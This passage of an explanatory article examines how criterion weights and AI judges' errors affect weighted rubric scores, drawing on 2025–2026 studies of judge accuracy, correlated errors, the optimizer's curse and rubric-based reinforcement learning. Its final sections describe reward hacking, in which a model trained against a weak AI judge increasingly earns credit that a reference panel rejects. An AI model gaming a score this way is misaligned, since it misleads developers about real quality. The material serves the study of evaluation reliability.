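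Equal weights were not quite neutral either, because the experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so together they worked like a single criterion with two thirds of the weight.

### The findings fix the shortlist

In Denver, the findings narrowed the choice to eight bullets, and the weights could only decide among those. Findings limit the choice in this way whenever people set positive weights and add up the weighted findings. An option that is worse than another on every criterion loses under any such weights, so a wrong finding can rule out a good option.

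Suppose the hospital considers a third device, C. The AI rates it 75 on benefit, 65 on safety and 58 on cost. Device A has 80, 70 and 60, so A beats C on every criterion, and the hospital wouldn't buy C whatever weights it chose, even if it counted only safety. Now suppose that the AI misread a safety report and C's correct safety rating is 85. C then scores 74.6 with the hospital's own weights, ahead of A's 73 and B's 72.

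Some options on a shortlist may not win under any set of weights. For example, the hospital might compare three devices on benefit and safety only. The first scores 90 and 50, the second 50 and 90, and the third 65 and 65. Neither of the other devices beats the third on both criteria, but the third's weighted score is always 65, while the better of the other two always scores at least 70, so a hospital that wanted the balanced device could not get it by changing the weights.

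Within the shortlist, however, the weights matter more than the flat maximum suggests. Wainer and Dawes both limit their results to criteria that are not negatively correlated. But on a shortlist with two criteria, an option that is better on one must be worse on the other, or it would have eliminated its rival. The table shows how much this matters for Dawes's two scores, X + 2Y and 2X + Y. The last column assumes that X and Y are normally distributed.

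| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between the two scores | Pairs of options that the scores rank differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 20% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |
| −0.8 | 0 | 50% |

In the first row, two people with opposite priorities rank seven out of eight pairs the same way. Mumpower and Hammond called this "false agreement" because the two people agree on the choices but not on what matters. In the last row, the two people's rankings are unrelated.

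Decision analysts have disagreed about how far to trust the flat maximum. Mukhametzyanov and Pamučar (2018), in *A Sensitivity Analysis in MCDM Problems*, report that von Winterfeldt and Edwards considered sensitivity analysis almost unnecessary where some options dominate others, while Ríos (1990) argued that the principle was not valid. The shortlist explains part of the disagreement, because dominance makes the weights irrelevant for the options it removes but doesn't help the hospital choose among the rest.

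### Written weights and effective weights

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) shows that a criterion with a weight of 0.5 often doesn't account for half of the decision, although people usually read the weight that way. In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights gives only the number of points on one criterion that offset a lost point on the other. A criterion's actual influence on the ranking, called its *effective weight*, also depends on how widely the options differ on it and how it correlates with the other criteria.

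In the simplest case, every option scores the same on a criterion, and that criterion has no effect on the ranking. Suppose the AI gives every device 75 for benefit, which has half the written weight. Benefit then adds 37.5 points to every score. Device A, with 70 on safety and 60 on cost, scores 70.5, and device B, with 80 and 65, scores 74.5. B would still lead by 4 points if both devices had a benefit rating of 20 or 100. The ranking depends entirely on safety and cost, although the benefit rating can still decide whether a device passes the threshold.

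Paruolo and colleagues measure a criterion's influence by its "main effect", the share of the variance in the scores that would disappear, on average, if that criterion were held fixed. In their example, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variance in the scores, and teaching and administration for 11% each. If all three have the same variance, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each of those two has a main effect of 0.66, against 0.23 for publications. (The three add up to more than 1 because correlated criteria share some of their influence.) A researcher could then fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, despite the equal weights.

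Real indices have the same problem. The 2009 edition of the United Nations' Human Development Index ranked countries on four indicators, with weights from 11% for enrolment in education to 33% each for life expectancy and income per person. All four indicators had main effects of about 0.8, and they were so strongly correlated that any one alone would rank the countries in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic".

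Negative correlations can have the opposite effect. Two of the five components of the Sustainable Society Index, the sustainable use of resources and a "sustainable world", had the same weight of 2/7. Holding the first fixed would reduce the variance of the scores by 67%, and holding the second fixed by only 9%.

*Weights and importance in linear aggregation* (Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, 2011) compares the stated weights in the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking with the indicators' main effects, rescaled to add up to 100%. Employers' opinions had a stated weight of 10% and a rescaled main effect of 24%, while the ratio of staff to students had a stated weight of 20% and a rescaled main effect of 9%.

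Changing the weights often can't solve this. Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would give each criterion its intended importance in five indices. For four of them, at least one weight would have to be negative, so a university, for example, would lose points for doing well on that criterion.

These measurement problems could arise without anyone making an error. An AI that supplies the findings also determines how widely they are spread. Suppose the hospital's AI rates almost every device between 70 and 80 on benefit, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Its safety ratings cover most of the scale, with a standard deviation of 15, and its cost ratings have a standard deviation of 10. If the ratings are uncorrelated, benefit accounts for 8% of the variance in the scores, safety for 76% and cost for 15%. If the AI spread its benefit ratings as widely as its safety ratings, benefit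 would account for 70% with the same weights.

When the devices are about equally beneficial, the small share is correct. But if the AI gives middling marks whenever a trial report is hard to interpret, the hospital's most important criterion becomes its least influential one, even though the weights stay the same. A supplier with its own aims could cause this deliberately.

The usual remedy is to standardise the findings, as Dawes did, so that every criterion has the same spread. Paruolo and colleagues note that this works poorly when a few options have extreme values, and that it makes scores from different years hard to compare, because the mean and the spread change. Standardising can also magnify the AI's errors. If all the devices are about equally beneficial, most of the difference between their benefit ratings is error, and standardising makes that error count as much as real differences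 in safety.

### Comparing the two directly

Suppose the hospital compares many devices whose correct ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points on each criterion, and the criteria are uncorrelated. If the hospital replaces its weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with equal weights, 11% of all pairs of devices change order. If it keeps its weights but the AI makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 6 points, 17% of pairs change order. This rises to 25% if the AI makes the same error on all three ratings of a device. Independent errors with a standard deviation of about 3.7 points would change the order of as many pairs as switching to equal weights.

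Both the weights and the errors have more effect when the criteria conflict, because a device's strengths then offset its weaknesses and the devices' scores bunch together. With a correlation of −0.4 between each pair of criteria, equal weights change the order of 25% of the pairs of devices, and so do independent errors of 6 points.

Mukhametzyanov and Pamučar studied a choice among eight sites for a logistics centre, using 11 criteria. When they simulated errors in the findings, the top three sites scored too close together for some of the ranking methods to separate them reliably. A small change in the weights would probably also change the choice between such close scores, as it does for devices A and B.

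Yang and colleagues make the strongest recent case for careful weighting, and their results also allow a comparison between the effects of weights and findings. They used six collections of paired answers, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. They gave every weighting method the same criteria and findings, and counted how often the higher-scoring answer was the one labelled better. Their own method, which compares criteria in pairs, beat equal weights on all six collections, by between 1.3 percentage points (80.5% to 81.8%) and 4.2 points (72.0% to 76.2%). They chose two of the method's settings separately for each collection, which may slightly inflate the gains.

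Asking a language model to write down all the weights at once worked less well, and on two of the six collections it did slightly worse than equal weights. There was a flat maximum here too. Once the more important of two criteria counted about twice as much as the other, raising the ratio further barely changed accuracy.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test on three of the collections with five AI judges. The table compares the difference between judges under equal weights with the largest gain that better weights brought for any one judge.

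| Collection | Accuracy with equal weights, worst to best judge | Difference between judges | Largest gain from better weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Chat | 66.8% to 74.0% | 7.2 points | 2.9 points |
| Chat-Hard | 77.4% to 80.5% | 3.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Precise-IF | 64.7% to 73.4% | 8.7 points | 4.2 points |

On two of the three collections, the choice of judge made about twice as much difference as the choice of weights, but on Chat-Hard the weights made more difference. The comparison is rough because it uses the best case for the weights and the gap between the best and worst judges. Still, neither the weights nor the findings mattered more on all three collections.

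Small gains in accuracy can also become larger when developers use the scores to train a model. Yang and colleagues trained the small language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on scores. Its win rate on a standard test, adjusted for answer length, rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights and to 23.5% with their own weights.

### Could other weights have put the students ahead?

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) breaks down essay scores by criterion. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored 30 Korean essays, six by school students and 24 by four language models, on a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. Because people supplied the findings, the study concerns the weights and not the errors of AI judges. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' 53.44, a gap of 18.35.

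Two formal criteria, spelling and a suitable register, produced 44.7% of the gap. Spelling also shows that a criterion's effective weight depends on the options being compared. Every reader gave every model essay full marks for spelling, so it could not affect the ranking of the four models, whatever its weight. But in the comparison with the students, it contributed 4.72 points, more than any other criterion.

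The rubric gave half of its points to expression, whereas the official framework the readers drew on gives it 10 out of 45. That weighting alone does not explain the models' lead over the students, which remained when Park and Han tried other weightings. Even without the two formal criteria, the models would lead by about 10 points.

The students did better on creativity of content, natural Korean phrasing, creativity of expression and avoiding repeated words, though only marginally on one of these four criteria. The four reduced the gap by about 5 points, while the other twelve criteria widened it by about 23. The students would draw level only if the four criteria counted about 4.6 times as much, relative to the rest, as they do in the rubric.

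Someone who values originality above everything else could defend such weights, but the verdict would depend mainly on creativity and natural phrasing, where the three readers agreed least. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, a single reader's marks reached only 0.09 to 0.19 on those criteria, compared with 0.61 for the total score. With only six student essays, a few different marks from one reader could put the models ahead again.

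## How often are AI judges wrong on single findings, and how far do scores move?

The calculations so far used invented error sizes, such as a standard deviation of 6 points or a 5% chance of missing a met criterion. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured the errors of real AI judges, mostly on yes-or-no criteria. Some measure *agreement*, which is how often two judges give the same finding. Others measure *accuracy*, which is how often a judge's finding matches a reference, usually marks by people. Accuracy can be low even when agreement is high.

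### Agreement between two judges

Rao and Callison-Burch had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge the same reports, which research systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI had written to answer ResearcherBench's 65 questions. Each judge made 2,793 findings, one for each system on each of 931 criteria. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of the findings.

| Weight of the criterion | Findings per judge | Judges agree | Average error rate of the two judges is at least |
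|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a nice extra) | 990 | 74.2% | 13% |
| 2 (a supporting point) | 1,422 | 80.9% | 10% |
| 3 (a core finding) | 381 | 80.8% | 10% |
| All | 2,793 | 78.5% | 11% |

The last column follows from the others. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no criterion, exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the rate of disagreement. High agreement doesn't rule out high error rates, because both judges can be wrong together.

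The judges disagreed most on the lowest-weight criteria, which limits the effect on scores. An average question has about 14 criteria with weights that add up to about 26, so a wrong finding moves the score by about 4 points out of 100 on a weight-1 criterion and about 12 on a weight-3 criterion. The judges still disagreed on about one in five findings on the core criteria.

In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash gave "met" and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "unmet". This doesn't show whether Gemini was too generous or Claude too strict, because people had not marked the reports.

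Both judges' averages over all 65 questions put the three systems in the same order. On single questions, the judges agreed on the full order in only 15 of the 65 cases and on the best system in 57%. A hospital buying one device is like someone with a single question, because it has no other choices over which errors could average out.

### Accuracy against human marks

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested five AI judges on 5,003 findings that people had also made. Three are ordinary language models from the cheaper, faster ranges of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The other two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation. The table shows how often each judge matched the human finding on the two sets of texts with yes-or-no criteria.

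| Judge | Students' chemistry answers | Chatbots' health answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Jev | 81.0% | 77.1% |
| Decider | 80.3% | 75.4% |

Every judge was wrong on roughly 20% to 30% of the findings, well above the 5% in the earlier example of an entry that must pass six criteria. If errors are independent, a judge with 80% accuracy gets all six criteria right 26% of the time, compared with 74% at 95% accuracy.

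Judges that give graded marks match the exact human mark less often. On essays by learners of English, with five levels per criterion, the three language models matched the human mark between 14% and 30% of the time. A single human rater matched the average of the other raters 51% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from rounding, because nearly half of the human averages fell exactly between two levels and were rounded up. On answers to questions from a Reddit forum, the judges matched the human marks more often than the human raters matched one another. But a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer did about as well as the judges.

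A mark that is one step off on a graded criterion changes a score less than a wrong yes or no does. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on their 100 synthetic conversations, it gave the exact mark on graded criteria 38% to 58% of the time and was within one step 85% to 93% of the time.

A judge's average accuracy across criteria can hide a criterion on which it is usually wrong. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's runs on the chemistry answers, Gemini 3 Flash was right on 81.0% of findings overall and on 96.9% for one criterion. On another, which asked whether a student deserved partial credit for an explanation, it agreed with the teaching assistants on only 5 of 32 answers, tending to give credit where they had refused it.

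### Errors on answers with known facts

Human marks contain errors too. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by constructing answers with known contents. Each of 15 science questions had a checklist of ten statements, and each answer contained a random selection of them. Where a statement was missing, the answer often had a false or irrelevant sentence on the same subject in its place. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer contained each of the ten statements.

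On the 180 answers for which the AI judge returned ten clear findings, 85 of the 1,800 findings (4.72%) were wrong. Nearly all of these errors gave an answer credit for a statement it didn't contain. The judge credited 10.4% of the missing statements and overlooked only 0.1% of those present. In one case, it credited an answer about refrigerators with including an expansion valve, although the answer doesn't mention a valve.

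This is probably close to the best case, because the judge only had to recognise sentences that appeared word for word. Its output was unusable for another 30 answers. If all the findings on those answers count as errors, the error rate rises to 18.3%.

Even the low rate matters when scores lie near a pass mark. Suppose an answer contains four of the ten statements and needs five to pass. The judge has a 10.4% chance of wrongly crediting each of the six missing statements. If those errors are independent, the answer has a 48% chance (1 − 0.896⁶) of passing. An answer with three statements needs two such errors and passes about 16% of the time. Zhu found that verdicts were wrong for 3.9% of the 180 answers with a pass mark of four, 7.2% with five, 10.0% with six and 8.3% with seven.

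The errors also clustered, with five of the 130 checklist lines accounting for 25 of the 85 errors and three of the 13 questions accounting for 46. Independent errors would have spread more evenly across the answers. Rubric designers might therefore remove a large share of the errors by rewriting a few lines.

People sometimes try to assess a judge without any reference, using statistics from educational testing such as KR-20, which measures whether answers that do well on some criteria also do well on the others. Zhu got a KR-20 of 0.522 for the judge's findings, which included 85 errors, and 0.523 for the correct findings, so KR-20 was almost the same with and without the errors. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

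### Does splitting the judgment help?

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the think tank RAND, tested whether AI judges do better on several narrow questions than on one broad one. It used five models on four kinds of work that experts had graded: school essays, biology answers, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and chatbots' replies to harmful requests. It measured the average distance between the AI's grade and the experts' grade, adjusted for the length of each scale.

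The simplest method put the whole rubric into a single request and asked for one grade. Its error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than the baseline AI graders' error. It sometimes matched or beat people without expert training, but that comparison covered only two tests, each graded by three such people. Splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. Adding up yes-or-no answers to a checklist had no consistent advantage.

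The result doesn't show that narrow findings are less accurate than broad ones. A model wrote the sub-criteria and an algorithm chose their weights, using 85 artificial examples, so either step might explain the result. The five models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1, are also well behind current ones. Still, Dev and colleagues give a reason to doubt that lengthening a rubric improves the score by itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tested language models with one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once, and reached the same main conclusions both ways.

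### Different judges make the same mistakes

If one judge is wrong on a fifth of the findings, one remedy is to ask several judges and take the majority, which works well when their errors are independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested whether they are.

The paper compared Jev's most confident errors, 12 from each of seven sets of texts with graded marks, with the three language models' findings on the same 84 items. The models gave the same wrong mark as Jev in 242 of their 252 findings (96.0%).

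Some of this overlap would occur anyway, because judges that all mark low will often choose the same low mark. To estimate how much, the paper calculated how often each language model gave that wrong mark on other items with the same criterion and the same human mark. The expected overlap was 50.3%, about half of what the paper found. For the Decider's most confident errors, the overlap was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%.

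Better models and longer reasoning did not help much. With more expensive models from the same three companies, 94.8% of findings repeated Jev's errors. When the original three models were told to reason longer, 97.2% did. The one clear exception was the set of essays by learners of English, where the language models repeated the Decider's errors no more often than expected.

The human marks are a weak point in this test. On items that several people had rated, Jev made 72 confident errors, 62 of them on items where the raters disagreed. Some of those 62 may be reasonable readings that lost the human vote. But the language models also repeated Jev's errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

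Agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. On all seven sets with graded marks, the judges agreed more with one another than with people. On one set of chatbot replies, agreement averaged 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and the human marks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

A calculation shows why adding similar judges helps little. Suppose every judge is wrong on 20% of the findings. In one case, all the errors are independent. In the other, every judge is wrong on the same 10% of the findings, perhaps because the criterion is ambiguous, and each judge's other errors are independent.

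| Number of judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of each judge's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% |

In the second case, adding more judges cannot bring the error rate below 10%, because the majority is always wrong on the findings that mislead every judge.

The measured gains were smaller still. The paper combined the judges into juries that returned the middle mark, and no jury was significantly more accurate than its best single member. It also tried a cascade, in which a decision model settles the items it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. With the three cheaper language models, the cascade never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight. On most of the sets with graded marks, the decision models tended to be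 less confident where they were wrong, so their confidence was a usable guide. But a cascade can beat its language model only on items that the decision model gets right and the language model gets wrong, and with Jev there were few of these. The cascades did save money, often more than half the cost of the best language model.

The paper cannot establish why the errors coincide. The models may have learned the same habits from similar training data, or they may read criteria more literally than people do. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria leave out. In that case, the mistakes come from the rubric, and its writers could correct them with better wording, whereas an extra judge would read the same incomplete text.

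### From wrong findings to a wrong score

To see how errors on single findings change a score, one needs two rates. The *true positive rate* is how often the judge says "met" when the criterion is met. The *false positive rate* is how often it says "met" when the criterion is not met. The share of criteria that the judge reports as met is then, on average,

reported share = true share × true positive rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

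Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula for the share of a model's answers that a judge marks correct. The formula applies equally to the share of criteria that an answer meets. In their example, the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3. With those rates, a system that meets 50% of its criteria gets a reported share of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%, and a system that meets 60% gets 66%.

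| True share | 0% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported share | 30% | 60% | 66% | 75% | 84% | 90% |

Systems that truly meet fewer than 75% of their criteria score too high, and those that meet more score too low. Every gap between systems' scores shrinks by the same factor, the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which is 0.6 here. A true lead of 10 points becomes 6, so random errors can overturn it more easily, but the order of the systems does not change on average. A pass mark offers less protection, because a system that truly meets 60% of its criteria would pass a mark of 65%.

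The answers in Zhu's study contained 55.1% of the checklist statements, and with rates of 0.999 and 0.104 the formula gives a reported share of 59.7%. The difference matches the excess of 0.46 statements per answer that Zhu measured. If researchers know both rates, for instance because people have marked a sample of the same answers, they can use the formula to estimate the true share from the reported one.

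The order holds only if the judge has the same two rates on every criterion. Suppose answer P gets the key fact right but is badly organised, while answer Q is well organised but gets the fact wrong. The fact has a weight of 0.6 and organisation a weight of 0.4, so P deserves 60 points and Q deserves 40. Now let the judge's rates be 0.7 and 0.4 on the fact, which is hard to check, and 0.9 and 0.2 on organisation, which is easy. The average scores are

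P: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50

Q: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60

Q wins, although the judge has no preference between the two answers. Each criterion affects the expected score in proportion to its weight times the difference between the two rates, which is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for correctness and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for organisation. A judge that is unreliable on a criterion therefore reduces that criterion's effective weight, and the people who gave correctness a weight of 0.6 won't see that this has happened.

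The difference between the rates can even be negative. In one small sample, Gemini 3 Flash marked the partial-credit criterion in chemistry as "met" more often for answers that the teaching assistants had refused than for those they had accepted. Students who deserved the credit therefore had a lower expected score on that criterion than students who did not.

### When the errors differ between the options

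A judge's error rates can also differ between the options. Suppose again that system X truly meets 50% of the criteria and system Y meets 60%. For Y, the judge credits 90% of the criteria it meets and wrongly credits 30% of those it fails. But X writes long, confident answers that touch on every topic, and the judge wrongly credits 45% of the criteria X fails.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 50% | 60% |
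| Reported share, same rates for both | 60% | 66% |
| Reported share, false positive rate of 0.45 for X | 67.5% | 66% |

X now ranks first. The order reverses if the false positive rate for X exceeds 0.42. It also reverses if the rates for X stay at 0.9 and 0.3 but the judge recognises fewer than 80% of the criteria that Y meets.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) states the general rule that the reported gap between two options equals the true gap plus the difference between the judge's biases for them. The judge's bias for an option is the share of criteria it wrongly credits minus the share it wrongly refuses. This is 0.5 × 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 17.5 points for X and 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 6 points for Y. Y's true lead of 10 points is therefore reported as a deficit of 1.5 points (10 + 6 − 17.5 = −1.5). Epidemiologists have known about this problem since the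 1950s, when they studied diagnostic tests whose errors differed between groups of patients.

Crayton looked for the effect in a real comparison. Six language models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, then received follow-up messages that applied different kinds of pressure. Crayton measured how often the models went on to make claims about the invented subjects. An automatic scorer labelled each response, using fixed rules and a language model for the unclear cases.

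The scorer agreed with the reference labels on 92.4% of a balanced sample of 288 responses. However, it wrongly flagged 1 of 38 harmless responses (2.6%) under one kind of message and 7 of 21 (33.3%) under another. Because these samples were small, Crayton could not rule out that the underlying rates were equal.

Crayton then compared different messages on the same 300 question-model pairs. The table shows the difference in how often the models made unsupported claims.

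| Comparison | Automatic scorer | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge, against a neutral one | +9.3 points | +2.3 points |
| Message that also insists the thing exists and asks for an unhedged answer, against a neutral one | +11.3 points | +7.0 points |
| The same insistent message, against one telling the model to assume existence and answer directly | −16.3 points | −16.7 points |

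Scoring errors accounted for most of the first effect, and what remained was too small to distinguish from zero. The third effect hardly changed. None of the comparisons reversed, so the study shows that uneven errors can create most of an apparent difference, but it has no example of them putting the wrong option first.

The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, and Crayton collected no human labels. A second model, MiniMax M3, disagreed with 4.75% of the labels. AI judges often repeat one another's errors, so the low disagreement rate is only limited evidence that the labels are correct.

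The ResearcherBench scores also suggest uneven errors. The table gives them out of 100.

| System | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 69.2 | 81.0 | 11.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 62.0 | 77.1 | 15.1 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 57.9 | 61.8 | 3.9 |

In Claude's scores, the gap between first and second is 7.2 points and the gap between second and third is 4.1. In Gemini's, the gaps are 3.9 and 15.3. If each judge had one pair of error rates for all systems and criteria, it would shrink every gap by a fixed factor, so the same gap would be larger for both judges. At least one judge's error rates therefore probably differ between systems or criteria, although with 65 questions some of the contrast could be chance.

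Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini Deep Research's lead over OpenAI's system was statistically significant when Claude was the judge but not when Gemini was. The benchmark's creators, who had used an older Claude model as the judge, put OpenAI's system ahead by one point. Even with the same questions, criteria and weights, a buyer who wanted the best of the three systems would have chosen differently depending on which model judged the facts.

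### Which conclusions survive added errors?

Researchers can also test a conclusion by adding errors on purpose and checking whether it still holds. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) did this in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, a study of who shapes the goals when people work with chatbots. Language models extracted the requirements for each task from 638 real conversations and judged whether the person or the chatbot had introduced or influenced each one. One of the researchers checked samples of the output and accepted 92.2% to 96.6%, depending on the step.

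The team then added errors to the judge's output. Each item had a set chance, up to 30%, of receiving one of seven kinds of error that the team had found in its own check, such as crediting the wrong speaker or dropping a requirement. The team repeated this 300 times at each error rate and counted how often each of its main conclusions still held.

| Conclusion | 5% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
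|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the goal-setting, chatbots most of the carrying out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chatbots contribute more to specific requirements than to broad goals | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chatbots shape goals more in technical tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chatbots' indirect influence on people's requirements grows during a conversation | 100% | 98% | 93% | 86% |

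The first conclusion had a very large margin. People did 75% to 89% of the goal-setting, and chatbots did 96% to 99% of the carrying out. At an error rate of 30%, the chatbots' share of the goal-setting rose by only 0.7 points and their share of the carrying out fell by 5.0 points, far too little to reverse either result. The fourth conclusion, which concerns a gradual trend, was the only one that the errors sometimes erased.

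Kim and colleagues drew the errors independently for each item, and errors of this kind affect an average over 638 conversations least. They did not test a judge that leaned towards one side, but their comparison of different judges suggests how large a lean can be. GPT-5.2, their main judge, judged that the chatbot had introduced 37% of the requirements, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B put the figure at 77%.

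## What happens when options are selected or trained on the AI's findings?

The studies in the previous section took the options as given and measured how far wrong findings moved their scores. Usually someone then acts on the scores. The hospital buys the highest-scoring device, and an AI company trains its model to write answers that score higher. Both uses favour whatever the AI has overrated, so errors that would otherwise average out tend to be overestimates.

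### The highest score is usually too high

Suppose ten devices are on offer and every one deserves a score of 66. The AI's ratings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 6 points, which gives each score a standard deviation of 3.7. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the ten belongs to the device with the luckiest errors. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best reported score averages

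66 + 1.54 × 3.7 = 71.7

That clears the hospital's threshold of 70, although no device deserves to pass. The figure of 1.54 comes from the probability that all ten draws lie below some value x. It is the probability for one draw, multiplied by itself ten times, and it gives the whole distribution of the largest draw. The problem grows with the number of devices:

| Devices, all deserving 66 | Average of the highest reported score | Chance that at least one scores 70 or more |
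|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0 | 14% |
| 3 | 69.1 | 36% |
| 10 | 71.7 | 78% |
| 30 | 73.6 | 99% |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It requires only that errors average out to zero; the options need not be equally good, and the errors need not be normally distributed. The best option's reported score is then correct on average. The highest reported score is never below the best option's reported score, so on average it is at least as high as the best option's true score. The chosen option's true score can't be higher than that, so its reported score is too high on average, unless the best option always has the highest reported score.

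The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures for three options with equally spaced true values, because a simulation error in the original paper had understated the effect. The table converts the corrected figures into points for a hospital whose scores have a standard deviation of 3.7.

| True gap between neighbouring devices | Average overrating of the chosen device | Chance of choosing the best device |
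|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.1 points | all are equally good |
| 3.7 points | 2.0 points | 73% |
| 7.4 points | 0.8 points | 92% |
| 11.1 points | 0.3 points | 98% |

When the errors are independent and equally large, the winner tends to be overrated most on the criterion with the largest weight, because errors there affect the total score most. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the winner of the ten equal devices is overrated on average by 7.5 points on benefit, 4.5 on safety and 3.0 on cost. The hospital's chosen device is therefore most likely to fall short of its benefit score, the criterion the hospital values most.

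Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the scores by Bayes' rule before using them, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the simplest case, the adjustment pulls each score towards the average of all devices:

adjusted score = average + [τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)] × (reported score − average)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the devices' true scores and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If true scores average 66 with a standard deviation of 5, the factor in brackets is 0.65, and a reported score of 73 is adjusted to 70.5. The chance that the device's true score is below 70 is then 43%, about twice the 21% chance when devices of every quality are equally common.

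The adjustment doesn't change the ranking if all scores are equally uncertain, but otherwise it can change the winner. A device that scores 74 on thin evidence, with a standard deviation of 6, drops to 69.3, while one that scores 72 on better evidence, with a standard deviation of 3, drops only to 70.4. The hospital has to estimate both standard deviations. If the AI overrates every device by 5 points, the adjustment doesn't remove the error, because the average is also 5 points too high.

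### From choosing to training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. This repeats selection over hundreds of rounds, with new options each time. Three studies from 2026 examine training in which the score comes from an AI judge and a weighted rubric. All three use GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average for its group, usually 16 answers, so only errors that differ between the answers matter, as in a ranking.

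When a model is trained on an AI judge's findings, systematic errors become more harmful than random ones. If the judge wrongly credits one answer by chance, the next round will probably push the model in another direction. But if it always wrongly credits a certain kind of answer, every round pushes the model toward that kind. The model then writes more of those answers, so the judge's error rate rises even though the judge hasn't changed. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, where the score rises without an improvement in the quality it was meant to measure.

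### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the company Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted rubric. One judge supplied the training scores. A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no part in the training, marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Because the weights were the same, any gap between the panel's score and the training judge's score came from differences in their findings.

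The team ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of their weight came from criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
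| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit that the panel rejects, medical | rises from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credit that the panel rejects, science | rises from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of what the model was newly rewarded for was wrong, according to the panel. With versions of Qwen twice and more than four times as large, the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

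HealthBench provided an outside check, using physicians' criteria and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The untrained model scored 21.4%. The model trained with the weak judge reached 29.3% at step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, while the one trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%. Training with the weak judge improved the model at first, but continuing past step 200 made it worse.

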